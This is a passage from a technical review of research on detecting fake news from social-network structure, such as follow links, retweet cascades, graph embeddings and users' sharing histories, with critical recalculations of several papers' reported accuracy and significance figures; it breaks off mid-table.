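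The precaution matters because most users shared only one story, and such a user becomes an "unknown" whenever that story is in the test set. The PolitiFact data contains 240 stories, half of them false, and 23,865 users who made 32,791 user–story pairs. That is 8,926 more pairs than users, so at most 37% of users can have shared more than one story. In the BuzzFeed data, with 182 stories and 15,257 users, the limit is 49%.

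With all the features, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, reached 92.9% accuracy on PolitiFact and 83.5% on BuzzFeed. Without susceptibility, which is based on what the sharers had shared before, accuracy fell about 13 points, to 79.6% and 70.4%. Guessing would get 50%, so the follow links, distances and counts carry some information by themselves. A classifier based on writing style, from the same research group, got 86.5% and 85.5%, so the network features were more accurate on PolitiFact and about as accurate on BuzzFeed. With 182 stories, the margin of error is about five points either way.

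Two weaknesses remain, though neither leaks test labels. The description includes no step for leaving a training story out of its own sharers' scores. If the story stayed in, the classifier learned from features that nearly revealed the answer, which the test stories' features did not, and this would probably lower its accuracy. The second weakness could inflate its accuracy. The stories were divided at random rather than by date, so a user's score could include stories that came out after the one being tested, which a real-time detector would not have.

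### Counting the pieces of a tree

Rosenfeld, Szanto and Parkes (2020), in *A Kernel of Truth*, also removed the sharers' histories. They used the cascades of Vosoughi and colleagues, which came without text, and discarded the time of every retweet. The accounts were already anonymous, but an exact follower count can identify a famous account, so they sorted such counts into a few broad ranges. The cascades also stopped before the fact-check appeared, so the verdict could not have affected their shape.

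They compared the remaining trees with a graph kernel, a function that measures how similar two graphs are by counting the small structures they share. Theirs was the Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel. It starts by giving each account a tag, and then in each round it replaces the tag with a new one that combines the account's old tag with those of its neighbours. Take the fork from the start of this section, and tag each account by whether it follows many or few people. Say that P and T follow many:

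| Account | Neighbours | Starting tag | Combined tag after one round | Short code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Q, R | many | many + (few, few) | 1 |
| Q | P, S, T | few | few + (few, many, many) | 2 |
| R | P | few | few + (many) | 3 |
| S | Q | few | few + (few) | 4 |
| T | Q | many | many + (few) | 5 |

The short codes become the tags for the next round. P's tag in round two is 1 + (2, 3), which contains information about S and T, two links away. The procedure counts how often each tag appears in every round, and those counts describe the tree, much as word counts describe a document.

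If the same five accounts are rearranged into a star around P, the starting tags are still two "many" and three "few". After one round the counts differ. Q, R and S all have the tag few + (many), which only R had in the fork, and no other tag appears in both trees. To get the kernel's value, we multiply the two trees' counts for each tag and add up the results. The starting tags contribute 2 × 2 + 3 × 3 = 13 and the first round contributes 1 × 3 = 3, for a total of 16. Rosenfeld and colleagues gave the counts directly to two classifiers, a linear one and a nonlinear one built from decision trees.

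A rumour can have many cascades. Rosenfeld and colleagues put all cascades of the same rumour in either the training set or the test set, so that the classifier couldn't score well just by recognising rumours from its training. They repeated each experiment 100 times with different random seeds.

The main experiments used only cascades with at least 600 accounts, which are a small minority, since just 4% of the cascades had 25 or more. Scores were worse with much lower minimums, because small cascades hold little information, and with higher ones, because too few examples were left. A detector built this way is of no use until a rumour has spread widely.

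### Shape or the kind of account

Rosenfeld and colleagues report F1 scores that must be for true rumours. These made up 14% of the cascades, and the best score without any information was 0.16, which is possible only for a rare class. A detector that always answered "false" would have an F1 of about 0.92 for the false class. The reported scores are therefore not comparable with F1 scores for false stories elsewhere.

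| What the classifier received | F1, linear | F1, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Tree pieces, tagged by number of direct reposts | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Tree pieces, tagged by rough number of followees | 0.68 | 0.77 |

Depth, size, breadth and the other measures that differed on average between true and false rumours were almost useless for classifying a single cascade. Each measure alone did about as well as guessing, and classifiers that combined 32 such measures did little better.

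Cascade shape alone raised F1 to 0.27 at most. A detector with 27% precision and 27% recall would have the same score and would miss nearly three quarters of the true rumours. We would expect such a small gain if size explains most of the difference between true and false cascades. Cascades may also have little structure to learn from. The median cascade that Rosenfeld and colleagues studied had a longest path of four, and Bourbon and Murimi cite work by Goel and colleagues showing that broadcasts from a single account dominate even the largest cascades.

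The score jumped when each account was tagged with its rough number of followees. Rosenfeld and colleagues' own experiment with the number of rounds suggests that most of the improvement over 0.16 came from the kinds of account that retweeted. They instead treat the jump as more evidence that the topology of a cascade reveals whether a rumour is true. With zero rounds, the classifier has only the number of accounts in each range of followees, with no information about links. The nonlinear classifier scored 0.68 on those counts. Two rounds of combining tags raised the score to 0.77, so the arrangement of the accounts added 0.09, and further rounds lowered it slightly. The linear classifier gained nothing from any number of rounds.

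Vosoughi and colleagues had already found a difference of this kind. People who spread false rumours followed fewer accounts, had fewer followers, tweeted less and had joined Twitter more recently than people who spread true ones. The distributions overlapped heavily, though. The proportion of users following fewer than a given number of accounts differed between the two groups by at most 13.6 percentage points. A gap that size is almost useless for classifying one retweeter. But in a cascade of 600, random variation in such a proportion is only about two points if the retweeters are independent, so even a modest difference in the mix of accounts can be detected. They aren't independent, which is one reason to expect a score well short of perfect.

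A classifier that used only the median number of followees scored no better than one with no information, so the useful signal must lie in the whole spread of followee counts, perhaps together with the number of accounts that took part, which the tally also includes. The tally might also identify an audience without names. If a popular account starts cascades for several different rumours, largely the same followers may retweet each time and produce similar tallies. Splitting the data by rumour would not prevent this, because the same audience can share different rumours. The anonymous data makes this hard to check, but if it happens, the classifier is partly recognising audiences.

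### Structural work from 2026

Newer mathematical methods have not made cascade shape much more informative. *Spectral Analysis of Fake News Propagation* (Cai and Zafarani, 2026) describes each cascade by its eigenvalues. These are numbers that summarise the tree's structure, calculated from its adjacency matrix and related matrices. The largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix, for example, is larger when a few accounts have many links. It is 2 for the five-account star, 1.85 for the fork and 1.73 for the chain.

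They gave classifiers nothing but structure, on a dataset from the Chinese platform Weibo and on Twitter16, an older benchmark that sorts stories into more than two classes:

| Input | Accuracy, Weibo22 | Accuracy, Twitter16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 47.9% | 23.0% |
| Graph convolutional network | 48.9% | 27.4% |
| Ordinary measures of shape | 59.7% | 33.0% |
| Features based on eigenvalues | 59.4% | 33.6% |

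The gain over guessing is 10 to 12 points, and the new features did no better than the old ones. The graph convolutional network hardly beat guessing on Weibo, which fits Karn and Jensen's finding that most of the accuracy on popular benchmarks comes from the text.

Cai and Zafarani also show why simple rules about shape fail. False stories tended to have a larger top eigenvalue, a sign of stronger hubs, among small Weibo cascades, but true stories did among large ones. A rule such as "false news spreads more broadly" would be right for one size and wrong for another. Cai and Zafarani then moved one outer account at a time in a cascade, always making the move that most increased the classifier's estimate that the story was false. The cascade went from a depth of 2 to 5 and became lopsided, but the estimate did not rise with every increase in depth. They conclude that the whole configuration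 matters more than any single trait. However, the exercise shows only what the classifier learned, and the classifier was wrong about two in five Weibo stories.

Ma, Qu and Wang (2026), in *Tracking evolving communities in fake news cascades using temporal graphs*, report a clearer difference. Their method, TIDE-MARK, divides the users in a cascade into communities and tracks them hour by hour. They used modularity to measure how distinct the communities were. Modularity compares the proportion of links that fall inside communities with the proportion expected by chance. On PolitiFact stories, average modularity was 0.617 for false cascades and 0.547 for true ones. The gaps were similar on GossipCop and on ReCOVery, a set of health stories. The communities in false cascades were also more stable over time.

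The TIDE-MARK comparison reflects more than network shape. The method gives each user numbers that a language model computed from their tweets, along with profile details such as follower counts, and finds communities by linking users whose numbers are similar. People who retweet in similar words could form a tight community by this measure without following each other. The comparison also uses only 30 false and 30 true cascades per dataset, and Ma and colleagues sampled each class separately, so the false and true cascades may differ in size.

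The difference in modularity was not tested as a detector. On PolitiFact, the average modularity of fake and real news cascades differed by 0.94 standard deviations. If modularity followed a bell curve with the same spread in both classes, the best single cut-off would classify about 68% of cascades correctly.

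## Classifying stories from follower lists alone

Su and colleagues' detector, UNES, is the most direct test of whether follow links can separate false stories from true ones, because it uses neither the cascade of reposts nor the sharers' earlier posts. It embeds each sharer's follow links without using true or false labels, adds up the embeddings of an article's sharers, and passes the total to a final layer trained on labelled articles.

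A standard final layer multiplies each number in the total by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. Because the total is a sum over sharers, each sharer multiplies the odds that the article is false by a fixed factor, just as each person from community A multiplied them by 7/3 in the earlier example. Training sets the factors, and accounts with similar lists get similar factors. An account with no links has a list of only −1s, so all such accounts have the same factor.

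### DeepWalk on six accounts

Perozzi, Al-Rfou and Skiena (2014), in *DeepWalk*, introduced the simplest embedding method in UNES, which learns from random walks along the links. Suppose accounts U, V and W are all linked to one another, X, Y and Z are too, and a single link joins W to X. A random walk that starts at U moves to V or W with equal probability. From W it goes to U, V or X, one time in three each. This is where a walk spends its first two steps, on average:

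| Walk starts at | U | V | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 21% | 33% | 38% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| **V** | 33% | 21% | 38% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| **Y** | 0% | 0% | 8% | 38% | 21% | 33% |

U and V have nearly the same row, while the rows for U and Y have almost nothing in common. DeepWalk learns from a sample of walks instead of writing out this table, which would be enormous for a real network. Su and colleagues counted accounts up to ten steps away as nearby. U and V end up with similar lists because both have to predict the same accounts.

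Predicting one account out of a million would normally mean computing a million probabilities. Perozzi and colleagues instead place the accounts at the ends of a tree's branches and predict the path to the right one, which takes about 20 yes-or-no choices. They wanted the distance between two accounts' lists of numbers to reflect social similarity, so that a classifier could generalise in networks where similar accounts tend to connect (homophily). DeepWalk learns a separate list for each account and no general rule for producing lists, so a new account needs new walks and more training.

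### GraphSAGE on the same six accounts

Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, introduced GraphSAGE to remove that drawback. It learns a procedure for calculating an account's list from the account's surroundings, instead of storing a separate list for each account. Each account starts with some numbers that describe it. In every round, the method takes a random sample of the account's neighbours and combines their numbers, for example by averaging them. It then joins the result to the account's own numbers, applies learned weights and a nonlinear function, and rescales the new list so that the squares of its numbers add up to 1.

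Training can work without true or false labels. For an account with list a, a nearby account on a random walk with list b, and accounts picked at random with lists c, the quantity to minimise is:

−ln σ(a·b) − Q × (average of ln σ(−a·c))

Here a·b multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results, σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and Q is the number of random accounts. Since every list has length 1, a·b lies between −1 and 1. A nearby pair adds 0.31 to the loss if its lists are identical and 1.31 if they point in opposite directions. For a random pair these values are swapped, so training makes the lists of nearby accounts more similar and those of random pairs less similar.

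GraphSAGE's results depend heavily on the starting numbers. Suppose each of the six accounts starts with only its number of links, which is 2 for U, V, Y and Z, and 3 for W and X. U's neighbours have 2 and 3 links, an average of 2.5, so U gets the pair (2, 2.5). Y gets the same pair. The two halves of this network are mirror images, so with full neighbour lists no number of rounds would separate U from Y, although DeepWalk separates them easily. GraphSAGE would capture the kind of position an account has but not which community it belongs to. Hamilton and colleagues describe their method as a continuous relative of the Weisfeiler-Lehman procedure, which Rosenfeld and colleagues used to compare cascades.

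If each account starts with its row of the adjacency matrix instead, U and Y differ from the outset. Su and colleagues describe the input only as "network connection features", but their formula applies the embedding method to an account's row, which suggests that they used the rows. They explain UNES by echo chambers, in which people who share false stories are close together. But if they used link counts, the best model would depend more on the kinds of account that shared a story, which also provided most of the predictive signal in Rosenfeld and colleagues' experiment.

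Su and colleagues also tried Cluster-GCN. Like GraphSAGE, it gave each account a list of 100 numbers, against 64 for DeepWalk.

### The 1,054 articles

The articles came from *FANG* (Nguyen, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2020), which assembled them for a model of the same name that combines follow links with the articles' text, their publishers and what users wrote about them. Snopes and PolitiFact had judged 448 of the articles false and 606 true. The articles came from 442 outlets, about 2.4 per outlet, so articles from the same outlet could fall in both the training and the test set. A detector could then classify some articles correctly by recognising an outlet's regular readers.

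Nguyen and colleagues warned that this kind of dataset becomes less complete as posts and links disappear. They had recorded 71.9 engagements per article. Su and colleagues, who downloaded whatever tweets were still available, had 46.3 tweets per article, although the two counts may not cover exactly the same kinds of post.

At most about a fifth of the accounts tweeted more than one of the articles. Su and colleagues report that 6,263 accounts, or 17.5% of the total, had more than 5,000 followers, which implies about 35,800 accounts. Their averages of 47.5 users per false article and 36.0 per true one imply about 43,000 user-article pairs, only about 7,200 more than the number of accounts. (Their overall average of 34.1 users can't be right, since it is lower than both.) Because sharers seldom appeared in an earlier story, UNES had to rely on their place in the network, which makes it a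 cleaner test of follow links than the detectors that start from susceptibility scores.

The researchers describe their limit of 5,000 accounts per list as the maximum that Twitter's data interface allowed, but it was the maximum per request. Twitter's developer documentation page *GET friends/ids* explains how to ask for the next 5,000. At 15 requests every 15 minutes, a single request for each of 35,800 friend lists would take about 25 days on one login, so stopping after the first page was understandable.

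Friend lists began with the accounts that the user had followed most recently, so the first page is not a random sample. Twitter's *GET followers/ids* returns follower lists in the same order. For an account with 100,000 followers, UNES would have received the newest 5%. Keeping only the first page shortened 17.5% of the follower lists and 10.6% of the friend lists.

Su and colleagues started from a dataset published in 2020, so when they collected the links of the people who tweeted the pie story, more than four years had passed since the tweets. Some of those people will have changed whom they follow in that time. A detector in real use would see the network as it stood when the story appeared.

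### 37 articles against 33

For the main comparison, Su and colleagues trained on 90% of the articles, validated on 5% and tested on the remaining 5%. The first two columns of numbers below are their accuracy and AUC. The last two are calculated from their published table, with an approximate 95% confidence interval for accuracy.

| Model | Input | Accuracy | AUC | Matching count | 95% interval |
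|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE (UNES) | Friends | 0.771 | 0.750 | 37 of 48 | 63–87% |
| GraphSAGE (UNES) | Followers | 0.729 | 0.737 | 35 of 48 | 59–83% |
| Cluster-GCN (UNES) | Friends | 0.708 | 0.707 | 34 of 48 | 57–82% |
| FANG | Follow links, outlets, text, stances | 0.688 | 0.752 | 33 of 48 | 55–80% |
| Cluster-GCN (UNES) | Followers | 0.667 | 0.700 | 32 of 48 | 53–78% |
| GCN | Same as FANG | 0.646 | 0.713 | 31 of 48 | 50–77% |
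| DeepWalk (UNES) | Friends | 0.641 | 0.505 | 75 of 117 | 55–72% |
| Word counts | Article and tweets | 0.607 | 0.610 | 71 of 117 | 52–69% |
| BERT | Article | 0.590 | 0.560 | 69 of 117 | 50–67% |
| BERT | Tweets | 0.530 | 0.544 | 62 of 117 | 44–62% |

Su and colleagues don't give the number of test articles, but it can almost be worked out from the table. The accuracies in the first six rows are all multiples of 1/48. The precision and recall in those rows also fit a test set with 20 articles of one class and 28 of the other, to within a rounding step in the fourth decimal. Five per cent of 1,054 is 53, so 48 is about the expected size.

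GraphSAGE then classified 37 of the 48 articles correctly and FANG classified 33. If the false articles are the smaller class, as in the full dataset, GraphSAGE caught 14 of the 20 and FANG caught 13, and GraphSAGE wrongly flagged 5 of the 28 true articles and FANG flagged 8. The intervals for the two models overlap almost completely.

Overlapping intervals don't settle whether GraphSAGE beat FANG, because both models judged the same articles. McNemar's test is designed for this situation, and Su and colleagues used it to conclude that GraphSAGE was better, with p below 0.01. The test ignores articles that both models got right or both got wrong, and measures how likely a fair coin would be to split the remaining disagreements at least as unevenly. The best case for GraphSAGE is that the models disagreed on only four articles and GraphSAGE was right about all of them. Four coin tosses all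 match with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴, so p is 0.125. Any further disagreements would have to split evenly between the models, which weakens the evidence. With five articles in favour of GraphSAGE and one against, p is 0.22. A common approximation to the test gives 0.046 in the best case, still well above 0.01.

With 48 test articles, no comparison among the six models can reach the reported significance level. The widest gap, 37 correct against 31, gives a p-value of at least 0.031 by the exact calculation and 0.014 by the approximation. Su and colleagues may have pooled predictions from several splits of the data before running the test, but the table doesn't show this, so the significance column can't be taken at face value.

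The AUC comparison is equally close. Twenty articles of one class and 28 of the other make 560 pairs, and FANG's AUC of 0.7518 corresponds to ranking 421 of them correctly. Its lead over GraphSAGE, at 0.7498, amounts to about one pair. Su and colleagues attribute FANG's lead to its more decisive probabilities, which lie near 0 or 1 while those of UNES lie near 0.5. That can't be the reason, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, and moving them all closer to 0.5 without reordering them leaves it unchanged.

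### The text models and the other test set

The accuracy, precision, recall and F1 of the four remaining models are again all consistent with a test set of 117 articles, 42 in one class and 75 in the other. If the text models were tested on a different set, the 18-point gap between GraphSAGE and BERT on article text is not a fair comparison, and McNemar's test wouldn't apply because it needs both models to classify the same articles.

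The larger class makes up 64.1% of those 117 articles, so a program that always chose it would be more accurate than any of the text models. The row that Su and colleagues label "Random" has exactly the precision, recall and F1 of such a program, but its accuracy is given as 0.474 instead of 0.641. The text models beat this program on macro F1, which penalises a detector for ignoring one class. Still, the text models are weak baselines, so beating them doesn't establish that follow links are more informative than good text analysis.

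DeepWalk's accuracy was 64.1%, the same as that of the program that always gives the same answer. Its precision and recall are possible only if it put 115 of the 117 articles in the larger class and two in the smaller class, one of them correctly.

GraphSAGE did learn something. Always choosing the larger class would get 28 of the 48 articles right, and a detector with that success rate would get 37 right by luck less than 1% of the time. Su and colleagues also found that GraphSAGE on friend lists beat FANG in accuracy and F1 with each of five amounts of training data, from 10% to 90%. These comparisons are the best evidence that the lead isn't pure luck, but they all use the same 1,054 articles, so they are much weaker than five separate confirmations. The next step would be to repeat the experiment on many random divisions of the data. The README for the FANG code, copied on Ecosyste.ms'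 *FANG* page, describes the published divisions as "representative of a fold", meaning one of several that the researchers could have used.

### Followers, followees and mutual follows

Su and colleagues conclude that friend lists are more useful than follower lists, but it isn't clear whether "friends" means followees or mutual follows. In the four-account network near the start, D follows B and C, and nobody follows D. D would have two friends if they are followees but none if they are mutual follows, in which case UNES would give it the list of −1s.

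Twitter used "friends" to mean the accounts a user follows, while the formal definition in Su and colleagues describes users who follow each other. Nguyen and colleagues link two users if either one follows the other, and their code also calls this friendship.

Su and colleagues probably used followees, despite their formula. They counted accounts with more than 5,000 friends "shown in their profile", and a Twitter profile showed how many accounts the user followed but not how many follows were mutual. Their table of links also suggests followees, since the median account had 674 friend links and 621 follower links, and the lower quartiles were 181 and 147. Nobody can have more mutual follows than followers, so mutual follows could produce those figures only if each one counted as two links. According to RDocumentation's *get_friends*, a guide to a tool for downloading Twitter data, Twitter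 let accounts follow more than 5,000 others only if they met certain requirements, which would help explain why fewer friend lists than follower lists were cut.

The two readings lead to different explanations. In a complete network, followers and followees are the same links seen from opposite ends. They give different data here because researchers download lists only for the people who shared something. If Maya and Tom both follow ReportQuickly, their followee lists include the site, so a random walk can get from Maya to Tom in two steps. Their follower lists include the site only if it follows them back, and would connect them only through somebody who follows both. If friends are followees, the result suggests that the sources people choose are more informative than the audience they attract. This would fit the finding of Grinberg and colleagues that exposure explains much of what people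 share.

If friends are mutual follows, most celebrities and news outlets drop out, and what remains is closer to a network of acquaintances. Su and colleagues say they got their result because friends have more interests in common than followers do, and because the cutoff at 5,000 removed less of the friend data.

The advantage is small, at two articles out of 48 for both GraphSAGE (37 against 35) and Cluster-GCN (34 against 32). GraphSAGE did better with friends at every amount of training data, so the difference may be real, but the evidence is too weak to design a data collection around it yet.

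### What "85% explained variation" measures

Su and colleagues also tried to show directly that people who share false stories cluster together. They plotted the DeepWalk lists in two dimensions, with red dots for users who had tweeted at least one false article and teal dots for users who had tweeted only true ones. The red dots gathered in one corner. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The top 50 directions accounted for 84.7% of the variation, against 58.6% for randomly generated lists, and they took the 84.7% as a measure of the difference between the two groups.

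The calculation doesn't use the colours. For example, if four accounts are at the points (10, 0), (−10, 0), (10, 1) and (−10, 1), the horizontal direction accounts for 99.75% of the variation, however the accounts are coloured. If the first two are red and the last two teal, each colour has one account on the far left and one on the far right, so an account's horizontal position doesn't help predict its colour. The statistic measures how well a shorter list can stand in for the full one.

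Even as a measure of structure, 84.7% is only about 7 points above the minimum possible score, because the top 50 directions in a set of 64-number lists must account for at least 50/64, or 78%, of the variation. The random lists scored 58.6%, which is impossible if each had 64 numbers. Either they were longer than DeepWalk's lists, which makes the comparison unfair, or DeepWalk's lists were longer than reported. The researchers also report the same figure, 0.8472, for the friend graph and the follower graph, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

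The plot has the same problem as the credibility map of Monti and colleagues. Most users tweeted only one of the articles, so a false article with a close-knit audience produces a patch of red by itself. A fairer test would try to predict users' colours from their lists, using only articles that the predictor had never seen. DeepWalk's results suggest how such a test might turn out. The final layer gave the same answer for 115 of 117 articles when it used the lists in the plot, so any pattern visible there was of almost no use for judging a story.

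### Which stories UNES got right and wrong

The twelve examples that Su and colleagues chose to illustrate successes and failures show one clear advantage of ignoring text, which is that the detector can't be confused by an article's language or a missing headline. UNES correctly judged two items that BERT got wrong, a French article in which a cartoonist recalled the Charlie Hebdo attack and a page whose only remaining title was the name of its website.

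UNES also correctly classified two articles about immigration, a true one about workers at a Trump hotel site and a false one about a deported man charged over a hit-and-run. The people who tweeted them formed two clusters in the embedding. Su and colleagues think this shows an echo chamber, which explains the correct classifications. But the sharers of any two articles with different audiences would form two clusters, even if both articles were true and appealed to opposite political camps.

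Besides the stories about peanut butter and Caitlyn Jenner, UNES misjudged controversies such as a true report of a blackface party at a Californian university and a false claim that a woman who had accused the politician Roy Moore worked for Michelle Obama.

The failures were also the busier stories. The six articles that UNES got wrong had 1,121 tweets on average, compared with 302 for the six it got right. Without the Roy Moore story, which had 3,913, the average for the failures is still 563. If sharers were independent, more of them should make a verdict safer. One explanation is that popular stories reach every community, so their sharers are uninformative. Another is the way UNES adds up its sharers. If each sharer's factor is too high by just 1%, an article with 800 sharers gets odds that are too high by a factor of nearly 2,900. The examples can't separate the two, and Su and colleagues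 picked them by hand. (Two of the failures also have more tweets than the dataset's supposed maximum for a false article, 750, so some of the counts must be wrong.)

Su and colleagues name three limitations of UNES. It did not do well when they combined it with text, it cannot account for changes in whom people follow, and it needs a better way to handle new accounts with few connections.

### Later tests

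Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of UNES. Su's doctoral thesis, *Automatic Fake News Detection on Twitter* (2022), reports a 12.0% gain in F1 over the previous best model, but this is the same result stated as a relative gain. FANG's F1 was 0.681 and GraphSAGE's was 0.763, a difference of 8 points. Su also added the user network to a larger system that picks out claims worth checking and compares them with known false stories. This raised the system's F1 by as much as 29.3% in tests on two datasets. The gain is encouraging, but the system also uses text, so its score doesn't show how well follow links work alone.

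In a related master's thesis, Mahmoud (2022) used the network around Twitter users to predict whether they would spread, check or refute fake news, with an accuracy above 93%. The method classifies users, so it would need a further step to classify an article shared by a mixture of them.

The data for a much better test already exists. For *Divide-and-Conquer*, Min, Rong and colleagues collected 27,155 news stories on five topics, with 2 million users and about 200 million follow links among them. Their detector also uses the posts and traces the replies, so its results don't isolate the effect of the links. But the *MC-Fake dataset* page of NaCTeM, the text-mining centre that hosts the data, describes a separate file that records who follows whom. Anyone with that file could run UNES on followees, followers and mutual follows in turn. With 5% of the stories held out for testing, the margin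 of error on an accuracy of 77% would be about 2 points, compared with about 12 for the 48 articles.

In such a test, a network-only detector might learn to recognise the readers of particular outlets, because Min and colleagues took their true stories from reliable outlets and their false ones from existing datasets. They also found that false stories involved more users than true ones in politics and Covid-19, but fewer in entertainment, health and the Syrian war. UNES's totals grow with the number of sharers, so a detector trained on political stories could learn to treat a large audience as a sign of falsehood and then wrongly apply that rule to entertainment stories. Testing the detector with the sharers' lists averaged as well as added would show how much of its accuracy came from the number of sharers.

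## Combining follower links with what users shared before

UNES used the sharers' follow links but not what they had shared before. Detectors with much higher scores usually use both, often along with profile details or the story's text. An account that has already shared twenty false stories is suspicious no matter whom it follows, so the follower network may contribute little to these detectors' high scores.

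### One graph for each story

Monti and colleagues collected 1,084 fact-checked claims that had spread on Twitter in 158,951 cascades between May 2013 and January 2018. They built a separate graph for each web address that carried a claim, with the tweets as nodes. Two tweets are linked if either author follows the other, or if the story probably passed between them. They guessed the source of each repost using the rule described near the start, which picks the most recent earlier sharer that the reposting account follows.

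For the four accounts in the adjacency matrix near the start, the rule gave a chain from A to B to C to D. The follow links connect the same three pairs, but D also follows B, so the graph includes a possible route from B to D that the chain leaves out.

Each link has four yes-or-no flags. In each direction, one flag marks following and another marks probable reposting. Each node has many details about the tweet and its author, such as the author's self-description, location, number of followers and date of joining.

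The model is a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. For D's tweet, the first layer calculates a score for each neighbour from the details of both tweets and the flags on their link. Suppose C, which D follows and probably reposted from, gets a score of 1.5, and B, which D only follows, gets 0.5. The layer raises e to the power of each score, which gives 4.48 and 1.65, and divides each result by their total. If we ignore D's own details, C gets 73% of the weight and B gets 27%. A second layer repeats the process, so D's tweet also receives information from A's, two links away. The model averages the results for all the tweets into one list of 64 numbers, and two ordinary layers use that list to predict whether the news is fake.

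### Which inputs produced the score

Using all of a story's cascades, the model had an AUC of 92.7%, averaged over five random divisions of the data. Each test set had about 226 stories, of which about 38 were false. Using only one cascade, the model had an AUC of 88.3%. For the single-cascade test, Monti and colleagues dropped every cascade with fewer than six tweets because smaller ones gave worse results. This left 5,976 cascades, less than 4% of the total, so the 88.3% doesn't apply to a typical cascade of two or three tweets.

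They then removed groups of features one at a time. User profiles and a group called "network and spreading" mattered most, and the model got an AUC near 90% with those two groups. But the second group contains follower and followee counts, the time and device of each retweet, and the number of replies and likes, as well as the follow links and estimated repost paths. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that rough followee counts predict a good deal by themselves, so the counts may account for much of that group's contribution too. Monti and colleagues never removed only the follow links, so we can't tell from their experiment how much the links added.

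Removing the words of the tweets raised the AUC for single cascades by 4 points. Fifteen web addresses accounted for 20% of the cascades, and people who tweet the same address tend to use similar words. Monti and colleagues think the model memorised the wording of the most popular stories. They had not used regularisation, the usual way to discourage this. They left the tweets' words out of the 88.3% result.

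The model might have memorised people in the same way. Monti and colleagues kept all of a story's cascades together in either the training set or the test set, but the same account could still share a story in each. A self-description, a location and a joining date together nearly identify an account, so the model could have learned which accounts share false stories without being given their sharing histories. A test in which no account appears in both sets would show whether it did.

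*User Preference-aware Fake News Detection* supplies the history openly, by describing each user through the text of their past posts.

### SAFER puts users and articles in one graph

*Graph-based Modeling of Online Communities for Fake News Detection* (Chandra, Mishra and colleagues, 2020) introduced SAFER, which uses a single graph of users and articles for a whole dataset. Users are linked to the articles they shared, and two users are linked if either follows the other. The researchers kept the test articles out of the graph.

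An article's initial representation is a list of ones and zeros, with a 1 for each word it contains. A user's initial representation is a similar list, with a 1 for each word that appears in any article they shared.

SAFER's best results came from relational graph neural networks, which have separate learned weights for each kind of link. In each round, the relational version of a GCN (R-GCN) updates the numbers h of user u like this:

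new h(u) = f( W₀ × h(u) + W_follow × (average h of the users linked to u) + W_share × (average h of the articles u shared) )

Here f is a simple nonlinear function and the W's are the learned weights. The general formula has one term like this for each kind of link, and the sums can be scaled in other ways.

Suppose Maya has shared four articles, one of which contains the word "divorce", so her own number for that word is 1. She has follow links with Tom, whose number is 1, and Ann, whose number is 0. If W₀ is 0.2, W_follow is 0.4 and W_share is 1, her new number before applying f is 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.25, or 0.65. An ordinary GCN would use the same weights for both kinds of link, so if Maya had 200 follow links, they could easily outweigh her four articles.

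Training adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the labelled articles correctly, and it also produces a list of numbers for every user. To judge a new article, SAFER averages the lists of the people who shared it, while UNES adds its lists up. SAFER then joins this average to a list from RoBERTa, a text model related to BERT, and passes both to a logistic regression, a simple classifier that weighs each number. The researchers trained RoBERTa separately on the first 512 word pieces of each article.

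### Celebrity gossip and health news

Chandra and colleagues tested SAFER on 20,350 articles from GossipCop, 23% of them false, and on 1,611 health news articles from HealthStory. They compared it with a simple vote that labels an article fake if its sharers have, on average, shared more fake articles than real ones. The scores are F1 for the fake class. The first row shows the score for labeling every article fake, which was calculated from the proportion of fake articles in each dataset and is not from their paper.

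| Detector | GossipCop | HealthStory |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "fake" | 37.4 | 43.8 |
| Vote on the sharers' histories | 77.2 | 8.2 |
| RoBERTa on the article's text | 68.6 | 57.5 |
| R-GCN without the article's text | 89.7 | 46.3 |
| R-GCN and RoBERTa together | 94.7 | 61.7 |

On GossipCop, information about the people who shared an article was much more informative than the article's text, but on HealthStory it helped very little. There, the R-GCN beat a baseline that always answers "fake" by only 2.5 points, and two of the other graph models scored below that baseline.

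Chandra and colleagues attribute the contrast to what users share. On GossipCop, 38% of the users in the graph had shared only fake articles, compared with about 10% on HealthStory. Another 57% on GossipCop and 74% on HealthStory had shared both kinds, and the GossipCop users in this group leaned more clearly towards one kind. In one GossipCop example, the people who shared a false article had on average shared 5.8 fake articles and 0.45 real ones. The people who shared a true article had shared 533 real ones and 97 fake ones.

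The figure of 533 makes sense because all the real articles in the GossipCop data came from E! Online, so someone who had shared that many of them had shared them all from one website. The graph model may have learned to recognise the site's regular audience, including any automated accounts that repost its headlines. If so, it would get the same score whether or not those people cared about accuracy.

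This shortcut doesn't work on HealthStory because its labels come from Health News Review, a website that rated individual articles on ten criteria. Chandra and colleagues counted an article as fake if it scored below 3 out of 5. Many of the articles came from established news organisations such as Reuters Health. A low score often means careless reporting, which the same outlet may produce one week and avoid the next. Readers who follow health news would share both fake and real articles without noticing much difference, and three quarters of them shared both.

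The vote's score of 8.2 makes sharing histories look less useful than they are. Since 72% of HealthStory's articles are real, most people have shared more real articles than fake ones, so the vote almost never labels anything fake. A better vote would compare each person's record with the average. In one of the researchers' examples, the sharers of a real article had on average shared 40 real articles and 20 fake ones, or 33% fake, slightly more than the 28% in the whole dataset. Chandra and colleagues took the graph models' lead over the vote as evidence that the models learn more than average sharing behaviour. But on HealthStory, always answering "fake" beats the vote by almost as much as the graph models do.

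The combined model's 4-point gain over RoBERTa on HealthStory is also uncertain. The test set had only about 90 fake articles, so each one changes recall by about a point. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers chose each model's settings by its F1 on the test set, trying up to 600 combinations for a graph model and 400 for RoBERTa. This makes every score higher than it would be on new articles, especially when the test set is small. GossipCop's test set had about 4,000 articles, and the gap there is far too large for this effect to explain.

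### Removing the heaviest sharers

Some GossipCop users shared a great many articles, and a model could learn to treat each of them as a label. From the start, Chandra and colleagues left out anyone who had shared more than 30% of the articles in either class. They then lowered the limit step by step and trained SAFER again, with the text still included:

| Users removed | R-GCN | Ordinary GCN | Hyperbolic GCN |
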